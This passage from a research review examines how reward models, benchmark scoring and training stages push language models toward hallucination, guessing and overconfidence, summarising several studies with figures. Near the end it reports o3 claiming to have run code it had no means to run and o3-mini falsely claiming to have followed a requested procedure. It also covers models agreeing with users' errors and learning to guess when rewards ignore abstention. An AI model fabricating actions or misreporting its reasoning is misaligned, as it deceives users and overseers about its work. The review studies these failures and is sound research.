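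The older model ranked plain answers correctly only about half the time, so it had little accuracy to lose from hedging, and its small loss is no sign of quality. The recent models are better at resisting wrong suggestions and at matching confidence to correctness, but they penalise hedges more.

Attempts to correct a bias can also overshoot. The Allen Institute curated its model's training data to remove a preference for long answers, and the model often scores a brief wrong solution above a correct one that explains every step. On GSM8K, it scored correct solutions above wrong ones 81.2% of the time, but only 56.2% of the time after the correct solutions were rewritten at greater length. The same change raised the DeBERTa model's rate from 49.5% to 83.7%.

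### Unfamiliar facts

These errors may come from gaps in the reward model's knowledge as well as from raters' tastes, because developers usually build a reward model from a language model, which has such gaps. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied how these gaps affect the reward model's scores.

They hypothesise that when training includes questions beyond a network's knowledge, the network learns a single "blind guess" for all of them, the response that gives the lowest total loss over those examples. At test time, it gives this guess whenever a question is unfamiliar. A policy's guess might be a plausible invention or "I don't know", depending on the training, while a reward model's guess is a score.

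To test this, they trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B to predict 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, using MMLU and TriviaQA. In the training data, half the answers to familiar questions were correct, while the answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct in one version and all wrong in the other. As the test questions became less familiar, predictions for both true and false answers moved towards 1 with the first version and towards 0 with the second. Whether a reward model overrated answers to unfamiliar questions therefore depended on its training data.

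Policies behaved similarly. When a correct answer earned 2 points and both a wrong answer and an abstention lost 3, the policy increasingly guessed as questions became less familiar. When an abstention earned 0 instead, the policy increasingly abstained.

For longer texts, Kang and colleagues used a factuality reward that adds 2 points for every correct fact, subtracts 3 for every incorrect one, and ignores omissions. A claim with probability q of being true therefore adds 5q − 3 points on average, which is positive only when q is above 0.6. If a policy adds a birthplace that has a 10% chance of being right, an accurate grader would score the addition at −2.5 points on average, so training would discourage it. A reward model that judges unfamiliar claims true 80% of the time would score it at +1 on average and encourage invention. One that judges them true 20% of the time would score it at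 −2. Such a pessimistic reward model would also discourage some true details, but it wouldn't reward false ones. Kang and colleagues therefore expected overestimates to do more harm than underestimates.

A standard reward model, as the paper uses the term, learns from answers collected independently of it. The one in the paper learned from texts written by GPT-3.5 and labelled by FActScore, an automated system that splits a text into individual claims and checks them against retrieved documents. GPT-3.5 probably gets many facts right that Llama 2 7B hasn't learned, so the training data can contain high scores for details the reward model cannot check. The reward model may then learn to usually give unfamiliar details high scores.

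Building a conservative reward model takes four steps:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model to do the task, here writing short biographies or plot summaries.
2. Have it write answers to a set of prompts.
3. Label those answers with the true reward.
4. Train the reward model on the labelled answers, starting from the same pretrained model.

The writer and the reward model start with the same knowledge, so they are unfamiliar with the same topics. On those topics, the writer mostly produces made-up claims, which get low labels. The reward model therefore learns to give unfamiliar claims low scores. Each kind of reward model needed 10,000 labelled answers per task, far fewer than direct grading during reinforcement learning would require.

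On new texts from the fine-tuned policy, the standard reward model greatly overestimated the reward for unfamiliar topics, and the conservative one did not. Kang and colleagues then trained policies with PPO, changing only the reward model. In biographies, an average of 47% of facts were true after supervised fine-tuning, 53% after training with the standard reward model and 64% with the conservative one. In plot summaries, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. The two PPO policies' outputs contained about the same number of true facts, so the difference came mainly from false ones. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the fine-tuned model described a small yellow dog living with a boy named Jimmy. The policy trained with the conservative reward model described it only as a series of short films featuring puppets, which is much closer to the truth.

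Training against the standard reward model gave lower factual accuracy than training against the conservative one, by 11 percentage points in biographies and 26 in plot summaries. Training against either improved on supervised fine-tuning alone.

Both reward models learned from factuality labels, which limits what the results show about ordinary RLHF, where human preferences could add the biases towards confidence and agreement. A second limit is that the conservative reward model trained on texts much like those the policy writes, while the other trained on GPT-3.5's texts, which differed more. Some of the conservative model's advantage may come from that closer match rather than from its pessimism.

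### A learner that confuses fluency with accuracy

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical account of how a model can settle on fluent falsehoods even though its reward favours the truth. In this account, a learner chooses between a fluent, false answer and a truthful one that may sound less assured. The reward model approves the false answer with probability p_F and the truthful one with probability p_T. The learner assumes that a single number θ determines both, with p_F = θ and p_T = 1 − θ. It therefore cannot represent a reward model that usually approves both answers, or neither.

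The learner adopts the θ that best fits the feedback on its own answers, meaning the value with the smallest KL divergence from the true approval rates. If a share s of its answers are false, this value is

θ = s · p_F + (1 − s) · (1 − p_T)

The first term counts approvals of false answers. The second counts disapprovals of truthful answers, which the learner also treats as evidence that fluency is rewarded. The learner then gives the false answer if θ is above 0.5 and the truthful one if θ is below 0.5, and this choice determines the feedback it receives next.

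Suppose the reward model approves truthful answers 80% of the time and false ones 70% of the time. A learner that always tells the truth arrives at θ = 0.2 and keeps telling the truth. One that always gives false answers arrives at θ = 0.7 and keeps giving them, because most are approved and it never learns that truthful answers would be approved more often. A learner moves towards falsehood if more than 60% of its answers are false, and towards truth if fewer are.

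| Approval of truthful answer | Approval of false answer | Learner that conflates fluency and accuracy | Learner that estimates both rates correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Below 50% | Truthful | Truthful |
| Below 50% | Above 50% | False | False |
| Above 50% | Above 50% | Either, depending on where it starts | Whichever is approved more often |
| Below 50% | Below 50% | Alternates between the two | Whichever is approved more often |

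Truth is the only behaviour that can persist for the conflating learner if and only if p_T > 0.5 > p_F. For a learner with accurate beliefs, p_T > p_F is enough. Xu and colleagues therefore attribute the problem mainly to the learner's beliefs, and they recommend shaping those beliefs instead of only correcting rewards. In their discussion of hallucination, however, they blame the combination of an imperfect reward model and a mistaken learner. In the second row of the table, the reward model approves the falsehood more often than the truth, so even a learner with accurate beliefs will choose the falsehood.

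It is doubtful that RLHF produces such a learner. At the KL-penalised optimum, only the difference between two scores matters, so approval rates of 80% and 70% have the same effect as rates of 55% and 45%. The conflating learner treats these cases differently because only the second pair falls on opposite sides of 50%. The 50% threshold comes from assuming that the two approval rates add up to 1. A neural network might make a similar mistake by learning from many prompts that fluent answers score well, then favouring them on prompts where the truthful answer would score higher. *Epistemic Traps* does not show that this happens in training.

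The team prompted six models, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to respond repeatedly to users whose questions contained factual errors. Each model could agree with the error or correct it, and received a reward with a set probability. Its prompt included the ten most recent rounds, so it could adapt without any change to its parameters. The team tested a grid of 100 combinations of reward probabilities, with 50 rounds in each and ten repetitions.

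The results resembled the predictions. Models mostly corrected the user when correction was rewarded more than half the time and agreement less than half. When both were rewarded often, outcomes varied widely between runs, and when both were rewarded rarely, the models kept switching. But repeating whatever was just rewarded and changing after a failure would produce much the same pattern, without any confusion between fluency and accuracy. The experiment also tested only whether models agreed with or corrected the user, not whether they invented facts. Xu and colleagues extend the result to hallucination by relabelling the two actions in the mathematics.

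### From isolated pairs to a trained policy

A policy does not necessarily learn a bias that its reward model shows when comparing two prepared answers. The policy may never write one of the two kinds of answer, or other differences in score may outweigh the bias. Fein and colleagues did not train policies to test how far the biases carry over.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) formalise the objection in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They consider a developer who removes one bias from a reward model and checks the result on a fixed set of answers. They prove that the same correction can succeed with one reference model and fail with another even though every measurement on that set is identical, including those that use the true quality of each answer. The outcome depends on the answers the policy tends to write.

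In a simplified case in the paper, the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as its length, confidence and true quality, and these features follow a normal distribution in the reference model's answers. A bonus of b points per unit of confidence then shifts the average quality of the optimal policy's answers by b · C / β, where C is the covariance between confidence and quality in the reference model's answers. The bonus therefore improves quality if the reference model's more confident answers tend to be better, and lowers it if they tend to be worse. This means a bias towards confidence is harmful only in some models, though it gives the policy no reason to keep a hedge that is useful to the user.

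The team also tested this directly by training Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model under which correct answers had lost 27 points when hedged. They trained for 600 steps with β = 0.02, using GRPO, an algorithm related to PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt. Afterwards, the model's average stated confidence and its accuracy on TriviaQA were unchanged, so the reward model's strong bias in isolated pairs had produced no measurable overconfidence.

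This is the best evidence against the claim that a biased reward model directly makes the policy overconfident, but it comes from one small model and one reward model. Meta had already trained the starting model as an assistant, so it may already have hedged too rarely for further training to make much difference. The confidence measure also relies on the model's stated confidence, which may not reflect how often it hedges in ordinary answers.

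The model did become overconfident when Lamparth and colleagues added a correction to the reward to discourage long answers, subtracting up to 8 points for every 100 tokens. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens as intended, but stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 while accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence also became a poorer guide to correctness. The chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU did not change, and how often the model gave in to users did not change significantly.

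They attribute the effect to the length penalty, which discourages hedging that the reward model already scores poorly. At the highest penalty, a ten-token hedge loses 0.8 points. Accuracy may also have fallen because shorter answers leave less room to work towards the right one. The original reward model did not produce the effect by itself, and developers who penalise length could cause it without noticing. The team surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases, and none had measured how the correction affected the trained policy's confidence.

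Finished models often state errors without a warning. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers. They hedged even fewer of their correct ones (11.1%), so there was still some connection between doubt and error. When a question left out information needed to identify its subject, only 27 of 471 attempted answers named an assumption or mentioned the gap first. A reward that penalises hedging would help to explain the missing warnings, but so would pretraining text and demonstrations in which people seldom express doubt. Figures from finished models cannot separate these causes.

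## The view that rewarding correct answers teaches guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that even an error-free grader can encourage guessing. They make this argument in the second half of the journal version of the birthday paper, after tracing hallucination to pretraining in the first half. They compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know the answer loses nothing by guessing.

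### One point or nothing

Suppose a model's best guess has probability p of being right. Under this scheme, a guess earns p points on average and an abstention earns 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Even a birthday guessed at random earns 0.0027 points on average.

The paper proves a more general version, in which the test-taker is unsure how the grader will mark. Each possible grader scores every answer either 0 or 1, with 0 for all abstentions and 1 for at least one other answer. Because the list of plausible answers is finite, at least one of them must have a positive chance of scoring 1, so its expected score is higher than that of any abstention. The proof does not require the grader to rank answers wrongly or to lack any knowledge.

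In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models that are identical except that one admits uncertainty and the other always guesses. The one that guesses has higher accuracy. Two OpenAI models resemble this pair on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer 63.2%. o4-mini scored higher on accuracy but made nearly four times as many errors.

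Of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only WildBench gave any credit for admitting ignorance. WildBench uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. A fabricated answer could therefore score higher than "I don't know" on WildBench too.

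### Penalising errors

The classic remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If an error costs L points, an answer with probability p of being right earns on average

p − (1 − p) · L

and an abstention still earns 0. To make answering worthwhile only when p is above some threshold t, the penalty has to be L = t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75 this gives 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure then gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining are equally good.

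| Threshold t | Penalty L | Average score if 20% sure | If 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

A grader can create the same incentive without negative scores by awarding t points for an abstention, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be correct. The two versions rank the options identically, but at t = 0.75 the gaps between scores are four times as large in the version with negative scores. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, switching to that version therefore has the same effect as dividing the penalty's coefficient β by four.

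### From exam scores to training

Kalai and colleagues mainly discuss how developers choose between models. Developers compare benchmark scores when they decide which data, architectures and algorithms to keep, so a technique that replaces wrong guesses and a few lucky ones with abstentions looks worse. This selection can happen without reinforcement learning. But the checkers that developers use as rewards in mathematics often score answers the same way, giving abstentions no more credit than wrong answers, so training with them also favours guessing.

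The effect on hallucination depends on whether the policy can learn the answer from the reward. In the earlier birthday example, if only the true date scores 1, optimisation at β = 0.5 raises the true date from 10% to 45% of replies and lowers false dates from 40% to 24%. False dates become rarer because the policy has learned the right date from the reward on this question.

The model learns no dates from the reward for people who never appeared in training, so only a general tendency to answer or decline can carry over to questions about them. Suppose training can change how often the model answers these questions, but one answer in five is still correct, so that answering earns 0.2 points on average. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives false dates 48% of the time, up from 40%, and at β = 0.05, 79% of the time. With a three-point penalty for errors, it gives false dates 1% of the time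 at β = 0.5. A checker that makes no errors can therefore reduce hallucination on the questions it grades and increase it on others.

Whether such a checker counts as an imperfect reward model is partly a matter of definition. It may be a short program instead of a neural network, and it never scores a false answer above a true one, but it is incomplete because it gives no credit for abstaining. This omission is harmless when someone wants a best guess in a quiz, but it may cause serious harm when someone is checking the load limit of a lift.

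A reward model trained on preferences doesn't necessarily have this fault, because raters can prefer an honest "I don't know" to an error. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues point out that this ranking has no numbers attached. If a correct answer earned one point, no answer earned zero, and a wrong answer lost 0.01 points, the scoring would match the ranking but still encourage any guess with more than about a 1% chance of being right.

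### Stating the penalty in the question

Since the right penalty varies, Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" evaluations, which include the scoring rule in the question. A prompt might specify that each error loses three points, or that only correct answers count and the model should make its best guess. Benchmark designers could add such rules to existing tests instead of creating separate hallucination benchmarks, which rarely reach the main leaderboards. When told that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and its accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%, so it had earlier scored lower because it abstained, not because it had less knowledge.

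The team also tested whether open rubrics would make a technique for reducing hallucinations more attractive to developers. With this technique, a model answers each question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they agree, it returns the first. Otherwise, it abstains. The table gives scores on SimpleQA without and with the technique.

| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | Score with one-point penalty, rule unstated | Score with one-point penalty, rule stated |
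|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The technique lowered every model's accuracy when the rule was unstated, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would reject it. It raised every score when the rule was stated, but the gains in accuracy came from a different procedure. For accuracy, the prompt told the models never to abstain, so the team replaced the agreement check with a step that picked the better of the two answers. That step might well raise accuracy when the rule is unstated too.

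The models generally abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the technique, so a model that always said "I don't know" would have beaten them. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users seldom state a threshold, and that their three categories ignore partial hedges such as "I would guess". They did not train a model on open rubrics. Other researchers have designed rewards that distinguish errors from abstentions, as in the training method TruthRL.

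### Training on questions that all have answers

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how training with a 1-or-0 reward affects abstention. They used PPO to train four small open models, two only pretrained and two already tuned to follow instructions, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. A correct answer earned 1, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0.

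Shi and colleagues tested the models before and after training on three sets of questions that have no determinate answer. One set contains 600 mathematical word problems, and another contains 1,032 factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. For the third, they had OpenAI's o3-mini make competition problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary condition, and people verified 246 of the results. In one altered problem, someone erases a number from a set of consecutive integers, and the solver must find it from the average of the rest. The original problem says that the set starts with 1. Without that condition the problem has several solutions, but a model trained in the standard way assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37.

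Refusals fell for all four models on all three sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Most of the trained models refused fewer than a tenth of the questions in each set. The initial rates were modest too, which limited how far they could fall.

In a second version of the training, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the problems with spoiled ones, on which only "I don't know" earned a point. The table compares the standard training with this version.

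| Model | Refusals, word problems | Refusals, factual questions | Refusals, spoiled problems | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 70% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 72% → 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 43% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 70% → 70% |

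The smallest model barely changed when spoiled problems made up 10% of its training, but it refused about 90% of unanswerable questions when they made up 30%. Accuracy on other tests of solvable problems mostly fell by zero to five percentage points, though it fell by three to ten on a set of 40 competition problems. The losses grew at a 50% share. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy, for example, dropped from about 55% to 45%. Flawed data may explain some of the losses. Two members of the team checked samples of o3-mini's alterations and judged only 87% of them correct, so the training also rewarded some refusals of solvable problems.

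This is good evidence for the exam argument, because the reward did not favour confident prose and the drop appeared within the same models. The repair is harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, even outside mathematics. In mathematics, the models distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems, since they kept most of their accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 99% on the factual test, but that test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that had learned to refuse every factual question would score 100%.

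### Three proposed causes in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers often train them with rewards that depend only on the final answer. In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, first circulated as *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) argue that this training increases hallucination. They derive three causes from the case in which a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0.

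Li and Ng start with noisy updates. In the simplest training algorithm, each sampled answer produces an update equal to its reward times the direction that would make that answer more likely. If the policy is right with probability p, a fraction 1 − p of its samples produce no update. The variance of the updates is proportional to p(1 − p). As p gets small, this variance shrinks, but the noise grows relative to the average update. The standard deviation equals the average update at p = 0.5 and is ten times as large at p = 0.01. Li and Ng call the variance itself extremely high when p is small, although their proof makes clear that the relative noise is what grows. With eight samples per question, a policy that is right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of getting no correct answer.

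The next cause is the pressure to explore, since the policy can find rare correct answers only if it keeps trying answers it knows little about. Li and Ng express this as a minimum probability for each unexplored answer, which implies a minimum entropy, and they infer that the extra randomness produces hallucinations. However, the minimum probability is a condition for learning to succeed, and a 1-or-0 reward doesn't enforce it. Once the policy has found the correct answer, the expected reward is highest when no randomness remains.

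Finally, training may fail to correct a confident error. If the policy always gives the same wrong answer, every sample scores 0 and the policy doesn't change. Li and Ng call this a spurious local optimum, although they note that it is strictly a minimum, since any shift towards a correct answer would raise the expected reward. Training cannot find that improvement because it uses only the answers the policy samples. A real network always gives the correct answer some probability, but if that is one in a million, training will in practice never sample it.

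A policy that always says "I don't know" would be stuck in the same way, because its samples also score 0. The last theorem therefore explains how confident errors can survive training, but not why training would produce more of them. Noise doesn't favour falsehood over abstention either. Under the exam argument, training does push a policy from abstention towards guessing, because a guess is sometimes right and earns a reward, while an abstention never does.

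### Conflicting comparisons

Li and Ng measured the effect by comparing six ordinary chat models with six reasoning models on three benchmarks. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, HalluQA does the same in Chinese, and in the part of HaluEval they used, the model has to choose the correct one of two answers. Most of the reasoning models did much worse. DeepSeek-R1 answered 45.2% of the TruthfulQA questions truthfully, compared with 53.0% for the chat model DeepSeek-V3, and it scored 51.8% on HaluEval, compared with 70.6% for DeepSeek-V3.

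Only two of the six reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning. The other four were smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 by fine-tuning them to imitate its written reasoning. One of these, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, answered 6.9% of the TruthfulQA questions truthfully, compared with 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Drops in the distilled models' scores cannot show the direct effect of reinforcement learning. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B also scored 11.6% on HaluEval, where guessing randomly between the two answers would score about 50%. It probably often failed to return a usable choice, which is a different fault from choosing the wrong answer. Li and Ng's results also contain a counterexample, since OpenAI's reasoning model o1 outscored the chat model GPT-4o on all three benchmarks.

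They also examined 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and traced most of the errors to faulty reasoning steps. This fits their suspicion of rewards that ignore the steps, and they propose a reward that checks each step against evidence. But the sample excludes questions that V3 had answered incorrectly and R1 correctly, so it can't show whether reasoning introduces more errors than it corrects.

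*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) groups released models by how their developers trained them. The first group had supervised fine-tuning on examples of long reasoning, then reinforcement learning. The others had only one of these stages. The paper compares each model's accuracy on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, an easier set of factual questions, with that of a related model without the reasoning training. The table shows two models from each group.

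| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Both stages | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
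| Supervised fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

All four models trained with both stages improved on both benchmarks. The three trained with reinforcement learning alone got worse, except that one gained 0.6 points on SimpleQA. Each of the five distilled models had a lower average score across the two benchmarks, so at least part of what Li and Ng measured can arise without reinforcement learning.

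The two papers reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of models, DeepSeek-V3 and R1. Both may be right, because recalling an obscure fact and resisting a popular misconception are different skills. In addition, Yao and colleagues report only accuracy, which does not separate false answers from abstentions. If R1 abstained less often than V3, it could have given more correct answers and more false ones.

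Some of the lost accuracy comes from repetition and self-contradiction rather than hallucination. Yao and colleagues found that DeepMath-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning alone, repeated the same flawed thought in 17.8% of its wrong SimpleQA answers, compared with 5.6% for GLM-4-Z1-32B. In one case it kept repeating an invented line of television dialogue and never reached an answer. A further 4.6% of its wrong answers contradicted its own reasoning, compared with 1.0% for the GLM model. A distilled model also contradicted itself when it concluded in its reasoning that Freddie Keppard founded a jazz group, which was the benchmark's answer, but then gave Fred Hager as its final answer.

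The team also measured calibration, or how well confidence matches accuracy. They asked each question ten times, took the share of samples that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence, and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap narrowed from 0.146 to 0.120 for the GLM model and widened from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero. Yao and colleagues also claim that models trained in a single stage partly lose the internal information about whether they will be right. They base this on a small classifier that reads the model's activations, but nine of its ten reported accuracies are identical to the models' scores on TriviaQA. The table probably contains a mix-up, and it can't support the claim.

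None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the reward. Yao and colleagues trained no models, and the developers used different data and amounts of computation. One of the four successes, Qwen3-32B, came from running the same model with its reasoning mode on and off, which measures the benefit of thinking before answering, not the benefit of a training stage.

### o3 and later models

OpenAI's o3 is the best-known case of a reasoning model that hallucinated more than its predecessor. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reports that o3 answered 59% of PersonQA, a set of questions about people, correctly and hallucinated on 33%. The older o1 answered 47% correctly and hallucinated on 16%. The smaller o4-mini did worse than both, answering 36% correctly and hallucinating on 48%. OpenAI explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which led to more accurate claims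 as well as more inaccurate ones, and said that finding the cause needed more research.

If both figures are shares of all questions, o3 attempted 92% and o1 63%. Of the 29 additional percentage points, 12 were correct answers and 17 were false, so the extra attempts were right about 41% of the time. o3 scores higher on accuracy, by 59 to 47, but if each error lost one point, o1 would lead by 31 to 26. These results are consistent with o3 guessing more, but the two models differed in other ways too, and OpenAI did not say what reward it had used.

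o3 also invented actions. Transluce, a research lab that tested a version of the model before its release, reported that it often claimed to have run code on a computer that it did not have. Among Transluce's hypotheses was that a reward for correct final answers gives a model no reason to admit that it cannot solve a problem. Another was that the system discards the chain of thought after each reply. When a user then asks how the model reached its answer, it has no record of its reasoning and may make up a plausible account.

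Halstead and Westover propose a related mechanism for o3-mini. If a user asks a model to work through a long procedure by hand and the model takes a shortcut, a reward model given only the reply cannot check whether the model followed the procedure. Other things being equal, it will therefore score a false claim to have followed the procedure above an honest admission of the shortcut. The lie scores higher only if the shortcut leads to the result that the procedure would have given. As this predicts, o3-mini lied about its reasoning more often when the prompt for a factorisation task revealed that the number was prime. The reward is again incomplete, but here it omits the reasoning behind the reply rather than credit for abstention.

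Later models do not show a steady rise in guessing. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a factual benchmark called AA-Omniscience. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and most of the rest are abstentions. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way*, a blog post from June 2026, quotes rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. On a more recent version of the benchmark, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, at 4%. A low rate is not impressive by itself, because a model can get close to zero by declining almost every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard.

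The Gemini results count against a strong form of the exam argument, in which competition for accuracy determines how often models guess. If that were right, leading models should abstain less as their scores rise, but some now abstain on nearly every question they cannot answer. Developers also compete on largely the same benchmarks, so the benchmarks cannot explain why rates ranged from 28% to 94% within a few months. Kalai and colleagues make the weaker claim that accuracy grading holds back further progress, and they accept that hallucination has decreased substantially since the early models.

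The incentives have also begun to change. AA-Omniscience's net score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones equally and doesn't penalise refusals, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more likely right than wrong. If developers now train for scores of this kind, the exam argument would explain the rise in abstention. But they may equally have changed their rewards because users complained about fabrications, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing those rewards.

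## The view that hallucination starts before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes how likely a model is to give each of the answers it can already produce. In the birthday example, the reference model gave a false date in 40% of its replies before reinforcement learning began, so a faulty reward cannot have caused those errors. Some researchers therefore look for the cause in earlier stages. They argue that pretraining produces falsehoods even from perfectly accurate text, and that supervised fine-tuning then teaches models to answer whether or not they know the facts. Reinforcement learning is the first stage that can penalise a model's own false answers. If this is right, the main problem with an imperfect reward is that it fails to remove errors from earlier stages, and training on it may still make the model more truthful.

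### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argued that a model that predicts text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions. Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to questions and abstentions. Their proof links writing true statements to judging whether a given statement is true, and shows that a model fitted to its training text cannot write reliably about matters it would judge badly.

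A probability threshold turns the language model into a classifier that labels statements true or false. If |E| is the number of plausible false statements, the classifier labels a statement true when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and false otherwise. Half of the test statements are true and come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are false and picked at random.

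In an invented language, people only ever state the birthdays of ten individuals, each equally often and always correctly. Ignoring 29 February, there are 10 possible true statements and 3,640 possible false ones. A model has learned eight of the birthdays. It has no information about the other two, so it spreads the 10% probability for each evenly over 365 dates. On average, 19.9% of the statements it generates are false.

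The threshold is 1/3,640, or 0.0275%. The eight known birthdays each have a probability of 10%, far above the threshold, while every statement about the other two people has a probability of 0.0274%, just below it. The judge therefore rejects all the statements about those two people, including the two true ones. Each true statement makes up 5% of the test, so the judge is wrong 10% of the time, about half as often as the writer.

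For any language model and any error-free source of text, Kalai and colleagues prove that

share of false statements written ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of true statements, and δ is the absolute difference between the total probability of all accepted statements under the model and their total probability in the source text. In the example, both totals are 80%, so δ is zero. The bound is 20% − 0.3% − 0, or 19.7%, just under the actual 19.9%.

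The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. A false statement that the judge wrongly accepts has a probability above 1/|E| in the model's output, but only half of 1/|E| in the test. The judge can also wrongly reject true statements. If these make up 20% of the source's text and δ is zero, the model must also give 20% of its probability to rejected statements. Each true statement among them has a probability below the threshold, so together they can account for very little of the 20%, and the rest goes to false statements.

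### Why pretraining discourages "I don't know"

A model can lower the bound by abstaining. Suppose the model in the example writes "I don't know" 20% of the time instead of inventing dates for the two people, and so makes no errors. The judge still rejects the two true birthdays, but the accepted statements, which now include "I don't know", have a total probability of 100% under the model and 80% in the text. With δ at 20%, the bound drops to just below zero, so it no longer requires any errors. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) work through the extreme case of a model that only ever writes "I don't know". It never hallucinates, and its δ is close to 1.

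Pretraining works against this escape because statements about the two people keep appearing in text, and a model that gives them almost no probability has a high loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which the loss changes when all the probabilities above the threshold are scaled by the same factor. While δ is above zero, rescaling them can still lower the loss, so a well-trained model should end up with a small δ. They call a small δ a weak form of calibration. This kind of calibration is about whether the model's probabilities match the text, rather than whether a chat model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

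Adding abstentions to the training text doesn't remove the problem. If half of the replies about obscure people are "I don't know", a calibrated model will abstain about half the time. The rest of the time it will still give dates, including for people whose dates it never learned.

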